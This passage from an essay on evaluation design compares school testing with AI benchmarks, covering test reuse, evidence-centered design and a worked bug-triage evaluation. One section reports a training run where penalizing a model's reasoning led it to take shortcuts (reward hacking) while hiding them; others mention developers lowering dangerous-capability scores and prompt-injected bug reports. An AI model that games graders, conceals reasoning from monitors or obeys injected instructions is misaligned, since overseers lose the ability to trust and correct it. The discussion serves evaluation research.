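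A diagnostic test set avoids this by including many questions about one suspected weakness. CheckList, a method by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), uses templates to produce hundreds of sentences that differ only in minor details. One set tested whether programs that classify opinions as positive or negative could understand sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time. Those systems are long out of date, but a developer can see from a result like this which weakness to work on. However, someone has to suspect the weakness first, whereas reading through failed answers can turn up problems nobody had thought of.

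EvalTree, by Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues (2025), covers every step of Sadler's loop. It uses a language model to label the ability that each benchmark question requires, then groups similar abilities into a tree, from broad ones such as geometry down to narrow ones. It then looks for branches where the tested model does significantly worse than a chosen standard. On a mathematics benchmark and a collection of real chat requests, EvalTree identified weaknesses more accurately than earlier methods. Training on data collected to target those weaknesses also improved models more than training on data collected in other ways. These results are evidence for both of Bennett's steps, the diagnosis and the treatment.

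The improvement still has to extend beyond the kind of question that revealed the weakness, and it may not. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, training on examples that resembled one test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on that test but not on audits.

### Neal's case for two systems

Schools have often tried to save money by using the same tests to measure students' progress and judge their teachers. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that no single system can do both well, because the features that make a test good for measurement also make it easy to coach for.

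To compare one year's students with the next, test designers repeat some questions, often 20% or more of the previous year's test, or try out new ones on other students. Otherwise, a rise in scores could mean that the test had become easier. Designers choose repeated questions that represent the whole test, so last year's test is excellent practice material.

They also keep the style of question stable. Designers discard questions that give odd results in trials, for example those on which strong students do worse than weak ones. Once a format passes these checks, designers have good reason to keep using it, and coaches can prepare students for it.

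This does no harm when teachers only want to know how their students are doing, because they have no reason to distort the results. When their jobs depend on the scores, they have a reason to, and this leads to the score inflation that researchers found in Kentucky, Texas and elsewhere.

Better question formats may not be enough to prevent this. Neal's evidence is the American examination for accountants, which had simulations and adaptive questions. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010. In 2011, the examiners changed the computer format without significantly changing the content. The pass rate fell by more than a tenth, then partly recovered the next year. Neal thinks that preparation companies had learned to coach candidates for the old format and then had to start again. Another possibility is that well-prepared candidates hurried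 to take the exam before it changed, which would have raised the 2010 rate and lowered the 2011 rate.

Neal proposes two separate systems. A low-stakes test would keep its repeated questions and stable formats, and measure progress from year to year. A high-stakes test would use new questions in unpredictable formats to judge teachers. Its scores would not be comparable between years, but they wouldn't have to be, because officials could group students who started at a similar level, rank them at the end of the year, and reward the teachers whose students ranked highest. Many university professors do something similar when they write a new exam each year and grade it on a curve.

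The case for separation depends on how people use the scores. Neal accepts that coaching may do little damage to an entrance exam such as the GRE. If able applicants are at least as good at learning test-taking tricks as everyone else, the exam still ranks applicants correctly. Likewise, a customer could still use a benchmark to identify the best model if every developer had prepared for it equally well. But the benchmark would be a poor guide to whether that model was good enough for the customer's work, or what its developer should improve next.

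Bennett is less strict about keeping the two uses apart. A final examination can support learning if preparing for it is worthwhile, and its results can help a teacher decide what to change next year. Neal could accept that too, as long as the teacher's pay didn't depend on how students answered the same questions next year.

### Development data and test data

Machine learning has its own version of the two-system solution. Researchers traditionally divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the first and use the second, the development or validation set, as a formative assessment to compare versions and find mistakes. They keep the third, the test set, as a summative assessment that gives a final estimate of how well the model works.

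| | Neal's low-stakes test | Neal's high-stakes test | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure progress | Judge teachers | Improve the model | Estimate final performance |
| Questions | Partly repeated | New every time | Reused constantly | Held back until the end |
| Formats | Stable | Deliberately varied | Same as the test set | Same as the development set |

The two approaches differ most in the last row. Researchers usually create the development and test sets by dividing one collection at random, so any format or shortcut that is common in one is common in the other. Such a test set can expose a model that has memorized the development questions, but not one that has learned to pick the odd answer out, because that trick would work on both sets. Neal's high-stakes test is meant to prevent this kind of coaching.

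The separation also weakens as the test set is reused. If a team tests its model on the test set, makes a change and tests again, it has begun to use the test set for development. This happens even if nobody sees the questions, because each score reveals a little about the answers. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015) showed how much this information can inflate a score.

Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and a developer can submit answers repeatedly but sees only the total score. It submits 100 sets of random answers. Some score slightly above 50% by luck. For each set that scores below 50%, the developer reverses every answer, which puts it above 50% too. The sets are now right about 51.3% of the time on average. The developer then submits the majority answer to each question. With $k$ sets and $n$ questions, the expected score is approximately

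$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. For 100 sets this gives 60%, and for 500 sets 71%, from a developer that knows nothing about the subject. On new questions it would be back at 50%.

Developers who are honestly trying to build better models do much less damage. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts model-building competitions. Competitors saw their scores on one set of data throughout each contest, but a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The two sets of scores usually agreed well, and the researchers found little sign of substantial overfitting (fitting the quirks of particular data). Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that had been heavily used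 for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models that had improved most on the old test had also improved on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder, and that reuse had not caused the drop.

Both studies are reassuring about choosing between models by their test scores, but less so about language models, whose developers can train on leaked questions or on thousands of similar ones. Such training reveals far more about the test than a score does.

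Developers also learn more about a test set from reading the failures than from seeing a score. Ng therefore recommends splitting the development set in two. The team studies the mistakes in one part and looks only at the scores for the other. If performance improves much faster on the part they have read, they have probably started fixing individual examples and need a fresh set to read.

AI evaluators can also get around one of Neal's difficulties. They can run old models on a new test to find out how hard it is, which lets them measure progress without repeating questions or formats. This works only while the old models can solve some of the tasks, and evaluators who send questions to a company's servers have to trust the company not to train on them.

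### When the penalty reached the reasoning

The same conflict arises when developers use a model's written reasoning to find out how it works. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small earlier training run in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high grade in training without doing the task properly. The run did not produce Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model.

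During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that tend to indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model might have stopped discussing shortcuts for some other reason, so Google looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change.

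The evidence comes from one small run, and the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are indirect. Other models might respond differently. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that models vary in how well they control what they write in their reasoning, and that Google's Gemini models are better at it than OpenAI's. A model with more control could presumably learn more easily to leave things out of its reasoning.

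The model's reasoning was still of some use at the end of the run, when it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts the model took. It had left some out even before the penalty had any effect, so it was never a complete record.

Graders can still have good reason to mark how someone reached an answer. A mathematics teacher can reasonably give marks for working, because learning to set out a proof is part of the subject. If a company wants a model to explain its calculations to customers, it can likewise grade the explanations. Grading the reasoning becomes a problem when the grader wants it to reveal behaviour that the model could hide. In that case, developers can read the reasoning without grading it, as a teacher might read a student's rough notes, so that the model isn't given a reason to tidy it up. If they find the model taking shortcuts, they can repair the tasks or the grading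 so that those shortcuts no longer raise its score.

### When a law depends on the result

Most benchmark scores affect a developer's sales and reputation. Three proposals put forward in the US Congress would add legal consequences, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

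Schools were tempted to raise their students' scores, but a developer seeking approval would be tempted to lower its model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could help to build a weapon. It could do this by testing the model with poor tools or too few attempts, so regulators would need to control the conditions of the test as well as the questions. They would also need an absolute standard, because a model could come last in Neal's rankings and still be dangerous.

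Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn much from developers' internal tests, including early signs of trouble that never reach a public report. But if those results could also block a release, staff would have a reason to run fewer tests that might reveal problems, or to record less. Regulators could reduce that risk by basing approval on their own tests and using the company's results mainly to decide what to test.

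## How would an evaluation be built on these lessons?

In 2003, Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond described evidence-centered design, a procedure for educational tests in which the designer starts with the claim that the test should support and writes the tasks last. Benchmark designers can be tempted to work in the opposite order, collecting tasks that are easy to score and then deciding what the scores mean. The Educational Testing Service, which produces the GRE, and the networking company Cisco have both used evidence-centered design, according to *Implications of Evidence Centered Design for Educational Testing* (2006).

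*Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) compares reasoning from test answers to reasoning in a court case. If a witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after someone stole one, that is evidence that she is the thief, but a friend may have lent her a different red car. Similarly, a right answer on a test supports a claim about the test-taker only if the tester can explain how the two are connected and rule out other explanations, such as a memorized answer.

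### From a claim to a task

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether students can use physics formulas to solve practical problems. In evidence-centered design, the teacher would work through four questions.

1. **What is the claim?** Here it is that a student can choose a suitable formula and apply it. The teacher first studies how people who are good at this go about it.
2. **What behaviour would support it?** The student picks a formula that fits the situation, puts the right quantities into it, and notices if the result is absurd.
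3. **What situation would bring out that behaviour?** The problems must allow more than one approach, or the student will have nothing to choose between.
4. **How much evidence is enough?** The teacher decides how many problems to set, of which kinds, and how to combine the results.

The third step also includes deciding what help to allow. As with calculators, the teacher should hand out a formula sheet only if remembering formulas isn't part of the claim.

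Designers usually go through the steps several times because some choices involve a trade-off. A vaguely stated problem, for example, shows how students make sense of a situation, but a student who can't get started on it provides little evidence of how well she calculates.

### Applying the procedure to AI

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centered design to benchmarks for language models. Its worksheet has 20 questions about what a benchmark measures, which tasks it includes, and how testers present the tasks to models and score the answers. Designers must describe each choice, justify it, and provide evidence that it works.

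Liu and colleagues filled in the worksheet for three benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. The papers that introduced the benchmarks described many of the choices but justified few. BoolQ, for example, is a collection of yes-or-no questions from real users. HELM's designers reused it to measure several things, including social bias, without explaining why the answers would reveal bias. The reason given for a scoring method was often just that it was standard. The researchers read only these three papers, so they could have missed justifications published elsewhere.

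Most people who use a benchmark didn't design it and need to know what they can conclude from it as it is. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for this. The first step is to decide whether a claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a textbook's algebra questions, or about a construct, such as reasoning.

They use GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to show that stronger claims need more evidence. To claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions like these, an evaluator mainly needs to show that GPQA covers the subjects well and that the result holds for other such questions. To claim that the model is good at answering science questions in general, the evaluator also needs to show that GPQA scores predict this, for instance by comparing them with scores on real graduate exams. A claim about reasoning requires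 still more, including evidence that GPQA doesn't mostly measure memory.

Salaudeen and colleagues would also require stronger evidence where a mistake could do more harm. They want independent replication before anyone relies on a model's reasoning in medical triage, but would accept less for a puzzle game. Their framework sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, and they describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective. The framework's main practical benefit is letting evaluators keep an imperfect benchmark and make a narrower claim.

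### What the makers of L2-Bench learned

L2-Bench, a benchmark from Oxford University Press and university researchers, tests how well AI models do the work of a language teacher or course designer. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining that work as 12 competencies, such as planning lessons and giving feedback. Experts wrote sample tasks, AI models drafted more, and the experts revised them. Each task has a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria.

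Before the benchmark was expanded, 39 postgraduate students reviewed 325 tasks. On average, they rated the tasks' realism at 4.24 out of 5 and the rubrics' ability to tell good answers from poor ones at 3.93. More worryingly, their agreement about which rubrics were good was no better than chance (−0.01).

Edgell and colleagues still see promising signs that the tasks measure a single underlying ability, because the ratings were very consistent across tasks (a consistency statistic of 0.95). But this is weak evidence, because the students worked in teams, and if some teams were generous about every rubric and others harsh, the ratings would be consistent even if the tasks had little in common.

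Only eight of the students had taught before, and they skipped more than half of the ratings. Experienced teachers may agree more, which the researchers plan to test. The pilot does show that people can find a task realistic without agreeing on how to judge the answers. Discovering this with 325 tasks took much less work than it would have with the planned 1,300.

### Many small observations

A single test, even a well-designed one, is a weak basis for a serious decision. Medical schools have tried to solve this problem with programmatic assessment, an approach developed by the Dutch education researcher Cees van der Vleuten and colleagues. *On the issue of costs in programmatic assessment* (van der Vleuten and Heeneman, 2016) explains how it works.

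A supervisor might watch a student examine a patient and then discuss what to improve, but the student cannot pass or fail on that observation alone. Other people observe the student in other settings, and a committee eventually reads the accumulated records and decides whether the student may move on to the next year. The committee spends most of its time on students whose records leave room for doubt, and it needs more observations for more serious decisions.

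*Assessment Fit for (More Than One) Purpose?* recounts Van der Vleuten's comparison of the observations to pixels in a picture. A few pixels may be the wrong colour, but the picture is clear from a distance. Like using multiple graders, combining many observations doesn't correct errors that all the supervisors share, such as being too generous.

In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Schut, Maggio and colleagues (2020), including van der Vleuten himself, reviewed 27 studies of the approach, and 14 of them reported that it produced enough information for sound decisions. But most of the studies measured satisfaction with it, and none measured whether students later performed better or patients were healthier. Teachers and students complained about the workload, and some teachers gave high marks to nearly everyone, which made progress hard to see. Many students also treated the supposedly low-stakes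 observations as high-stakes.

### A worked example: triaging bug reports

Suppose an open-source database project receives 500 bug reports a month. A maintainer triages each one, deciding whether it describes a real bug, whether someone has already reported it, who should deal with it and how soon. About ten reports a month, not counting duplicates, turn out to be urgent because the bug destroys data or lets attackers in. The project wants a model to do this triage with nobody checking its decisions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

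The evaluation would test the claim that, on new reports to this project, the model's decisions are about as good as the maintainers' and it misses fewer than 5% of urgent reports. Missing a report means closing it or treating it as routine. The project can measure all of this directly, so it doesn't need a theory of what it means to understand a bug.

To support the claim that it can triage bug reports, a model would have to ask for details when a report is too vague to act on, tell apart two bugs that produce the same error message, and recognize a serious bug even when the person reporting it does not. It would also have to ignore instructions hidden in a report, such as an order to close all the others, because anyone on the internet can submit a report.

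A good score could have other explanations. The model might have learned in training how the project handled old reports, or it might look up what happened to them. It might judge urgency by how alarmed the writer sounds. Because 98% of reports aren't urgent, a model that never marked a report urgent would be right about urgency 98% of the time.

**Sampling.** The project uses all the reports from the past six months, about 3,000, provided the model's training data ended before that period began. The maintainers already know which 60 were urgent. The model triages all the reports, and the project then checks every urgent one and a random sample of 600 others. A purely random sample of 600 would contain only about 12 urgent reports, too few to estimate how often the model misses them.

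For each report, the tester restores the project's code and records to their state when the report arrived and blocks searches that could reveal what happened next. The model gets one attempt, with the same prompt, tools and time limit it would have in real use. The team can use older reports to improve the prompt, but must stop changing it before the test begins.

**Graders.** For each of the 600 ordinary reports, two maintainers who didn't handle it see the model's decision and the project's, without knowing which is which. They mark each decision as acceptable or unacceptable, and a third maintainer settles disagreements. Because of what happened with L2-Bench, they first test their criteria on 50 older reports and rewrite any criteria they interpret differently.

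For the audit set, someone outside the team writes reports of 60 new urgent bugs, each in two versions with the same facts. One version sounds like an experienced programmer, and the other like a calm beginner who doesn't realize the bug is serious. The pairs work like the style audit items in self-monitoring tests. If the model catches the bugs in the first version but misses them in the second, it is relying on the wording. The same person also writes 20 reports that contain hidden instructions.

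### What would refute the claim

The project should write down what each result would mean before it runs the test.

| Test | Supports the claim | Refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 60 real urgent reports | None missed | Seven or more missed |
| 600 ordinary reports | Less than 5 points worse than maintainers, even at the edge of the margin of error | More than 5 points worse, even at the edge of the margin of error |
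| 60 urgent bugs in a beginner's words | None missed | Seven or more missed |
| 20 reports with hidden instructions | None obeyed | Any obeyed |

One obeyed instruction in the last column is enough to refute the claim, because an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it again.

The limits for urgent reports follow from the 5% in the claim. A model that missed exactly 5% of urgent reports would catch all 60 with a probability of

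$$0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%,$$

so a perfect result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The same model would miss seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven misses are good evidence that the true rate is higher. With one to six misses, the project cannot tell, and maintainers should keep checking the model's decisions.

For the ordinary reports, suppose the graders accept 92% of the maintainers' decisions and 90% of the model's, and that on 12% of reports they accept only one of the two. The standard error of the difference is then

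$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12-0.02^2}{600}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The model is 2 points worse, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points. It could therefore be as much as 4.8 points worse, which is still a narrow pass.

Even a model that misses only 1% of urgent reports has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 60 and failing this part of the test. The project could plan to add the next 33 urgent reports if the model misses exactly one, which would take just over three months. One miss in 93 is again good evidence of a miss rate below 5%. But the extension also raises the chance that a model with a 5% miss rate passes, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

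With a miss rate of 5%, the model would still miss about six urgent reports a year. If hospitals depend on the database, the project might insist on less than 1%. It would then need 299 urgent reports without a miss. Collecting them would take two and a half years, and by then the project would probably be using a different model. It could combine reports from several similar projects, but would have to assume that the model does equally well on all of them. If that assumption is too risky, the project should not let the model work unsupervised.

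As in programmatic assessment, the project can match each decision to the evidence it has, handing work over to the model in stages. Sending a report to the wrong person is easy to fix, so good results on the 600 ordinary reports may be enough to let the model assign reports by itself. Letting it close reports without a check should require good results on all four tests. Maintainers could then review 50 random decisions a month and repeat the full test whenever the model or its prompt changes.

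### Why three states dropped their tests

A carefully designed evaluation can still be abandoned. California, Kentucky and Maryland built ambitious performance assessments in the 1990s, and all three had dropped them by 2002.

California's test, first given across the state in 1993, asked students to write about what they had read and to explain their mathematical reasoning. Some parents and religious groups objected to the reading passages and to questions about students' feelings. To save money, the state had scored only a sample of the students' work, and a committee led by Lee Cronbach found in 1994 that the results for many schools were too imprecise. Governor Pete Wilson, who wanted scores for individual students, vetoed the programme's renewal that year.

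Kentucky's KIRIS lasted longer, although students' gains on it did not show up on NAEP. The state first dropped the hands-on tasks because it couldn't make their scores comparable from year to year. In 1997, after a scoring error, it dismissed the company that ran the tests. The next year, the legislature voted to replace KIRIS with a test that included multiple-choice questions but kept written answers and writing portfolios.

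Maryland's students spent several days on long tasks, some of which they began in groups. Each student took only part of the test, so it produced scores for schools but not dependable scores for individuals. In 2001, some districts' results changed so sharply that officials delayed publishing them to look for errors. A few months later, the federal No Child Left Behind Act required states to report individual scores, and Maryland replaced the test.

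Cost made these problems harder to solve. In 1993, the US General Accounting Office estimated that tests with performance tasks cost about $33 per student, compared with $16 for multiple-choice tests. California could have scored more student work if scoring had been cheaper. To report dependable individual scores, Maryland would have needed each student to do many more tasks. In both states, politicians wanted something the test was not designed to provide.

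Vermont's portfolios had the least reliable scores, but many teachers liked the portfolios' effect on lessons. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993) found in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* that mathematics teachers reported spending substantially more time on problem solving and on having students explain their work. In about half the schools where the researchers held interviews, staff had begun using portfolios in grades or subjects where the state didn't require them. Many teachers and principals considered the programme burdensome but worthwhile.

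Teachers may have overstated how much their lessons had changed, and the study had no separate test of whether students had learned more. RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) concludes that the programme had promising effects on teaching but had largely failed to provide good data about students.

Some of what made the portfolios useful to teachers also made the scores worse. Vermont trained all its teachers to grade because grading would help them teach, but a small group of highly trained graders would have been more consistent. Giving able students less help with revisions may be good teaching, but it was one reason the scores weren't comparable.

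### What expert grading costs

Expert-graded AI evaluations are also expensive. The table estimates the cost of three of them, assuming that experts are paid $100 an hour.

| Work | Expert hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Checking L2-Bench's 1,300 tasks and some answers to them (planned) | About 2,400 | $240,000 |
| Comparing a model's work with an expert's once for each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks | More than 1,320 | More than $132,000 |
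| The invented triage evaluation | About 250 | $25,000 |

The figure for the triage evaluation assumes that two maintainers each spend ten minutes on each of 600 reports (200 hours), that a third spends ten minutes on each of 120 disagreements (20 hours), and that writing the audit reports takes 30 hours. L2-Bench will cost less in cash than its figure in the table, because most of its experts will be volunteers.

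Running a model can cost as much as a small expert-graded evaluation, as ARC Prize's $17,000 and $26,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra did. But experts would need more than 13,000 hours to grade ten models on all of GDPval's tasks. For L2-Bench, experts do much of their work before the benchmark's release, and a model grader will then score each new model. This will be much cheaper, but the scores will be no more reliable than the grader.

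Medical schools save money by giving the same test to more students. Van der Vleuten and Heeneman estimate that, with 100 students in each year, a test taken by all six years costs about €87 per student in staff time, compared with €270 for a test taken by only one year. Using the same tasks for many AI models also spreads the cost of writing them, but experts still have to grade each model's work. Evaluators can reduce grading costs by having experts grade a random sample and a model grade the rest, as long as they use the sample to check that the model grader is still accurate.
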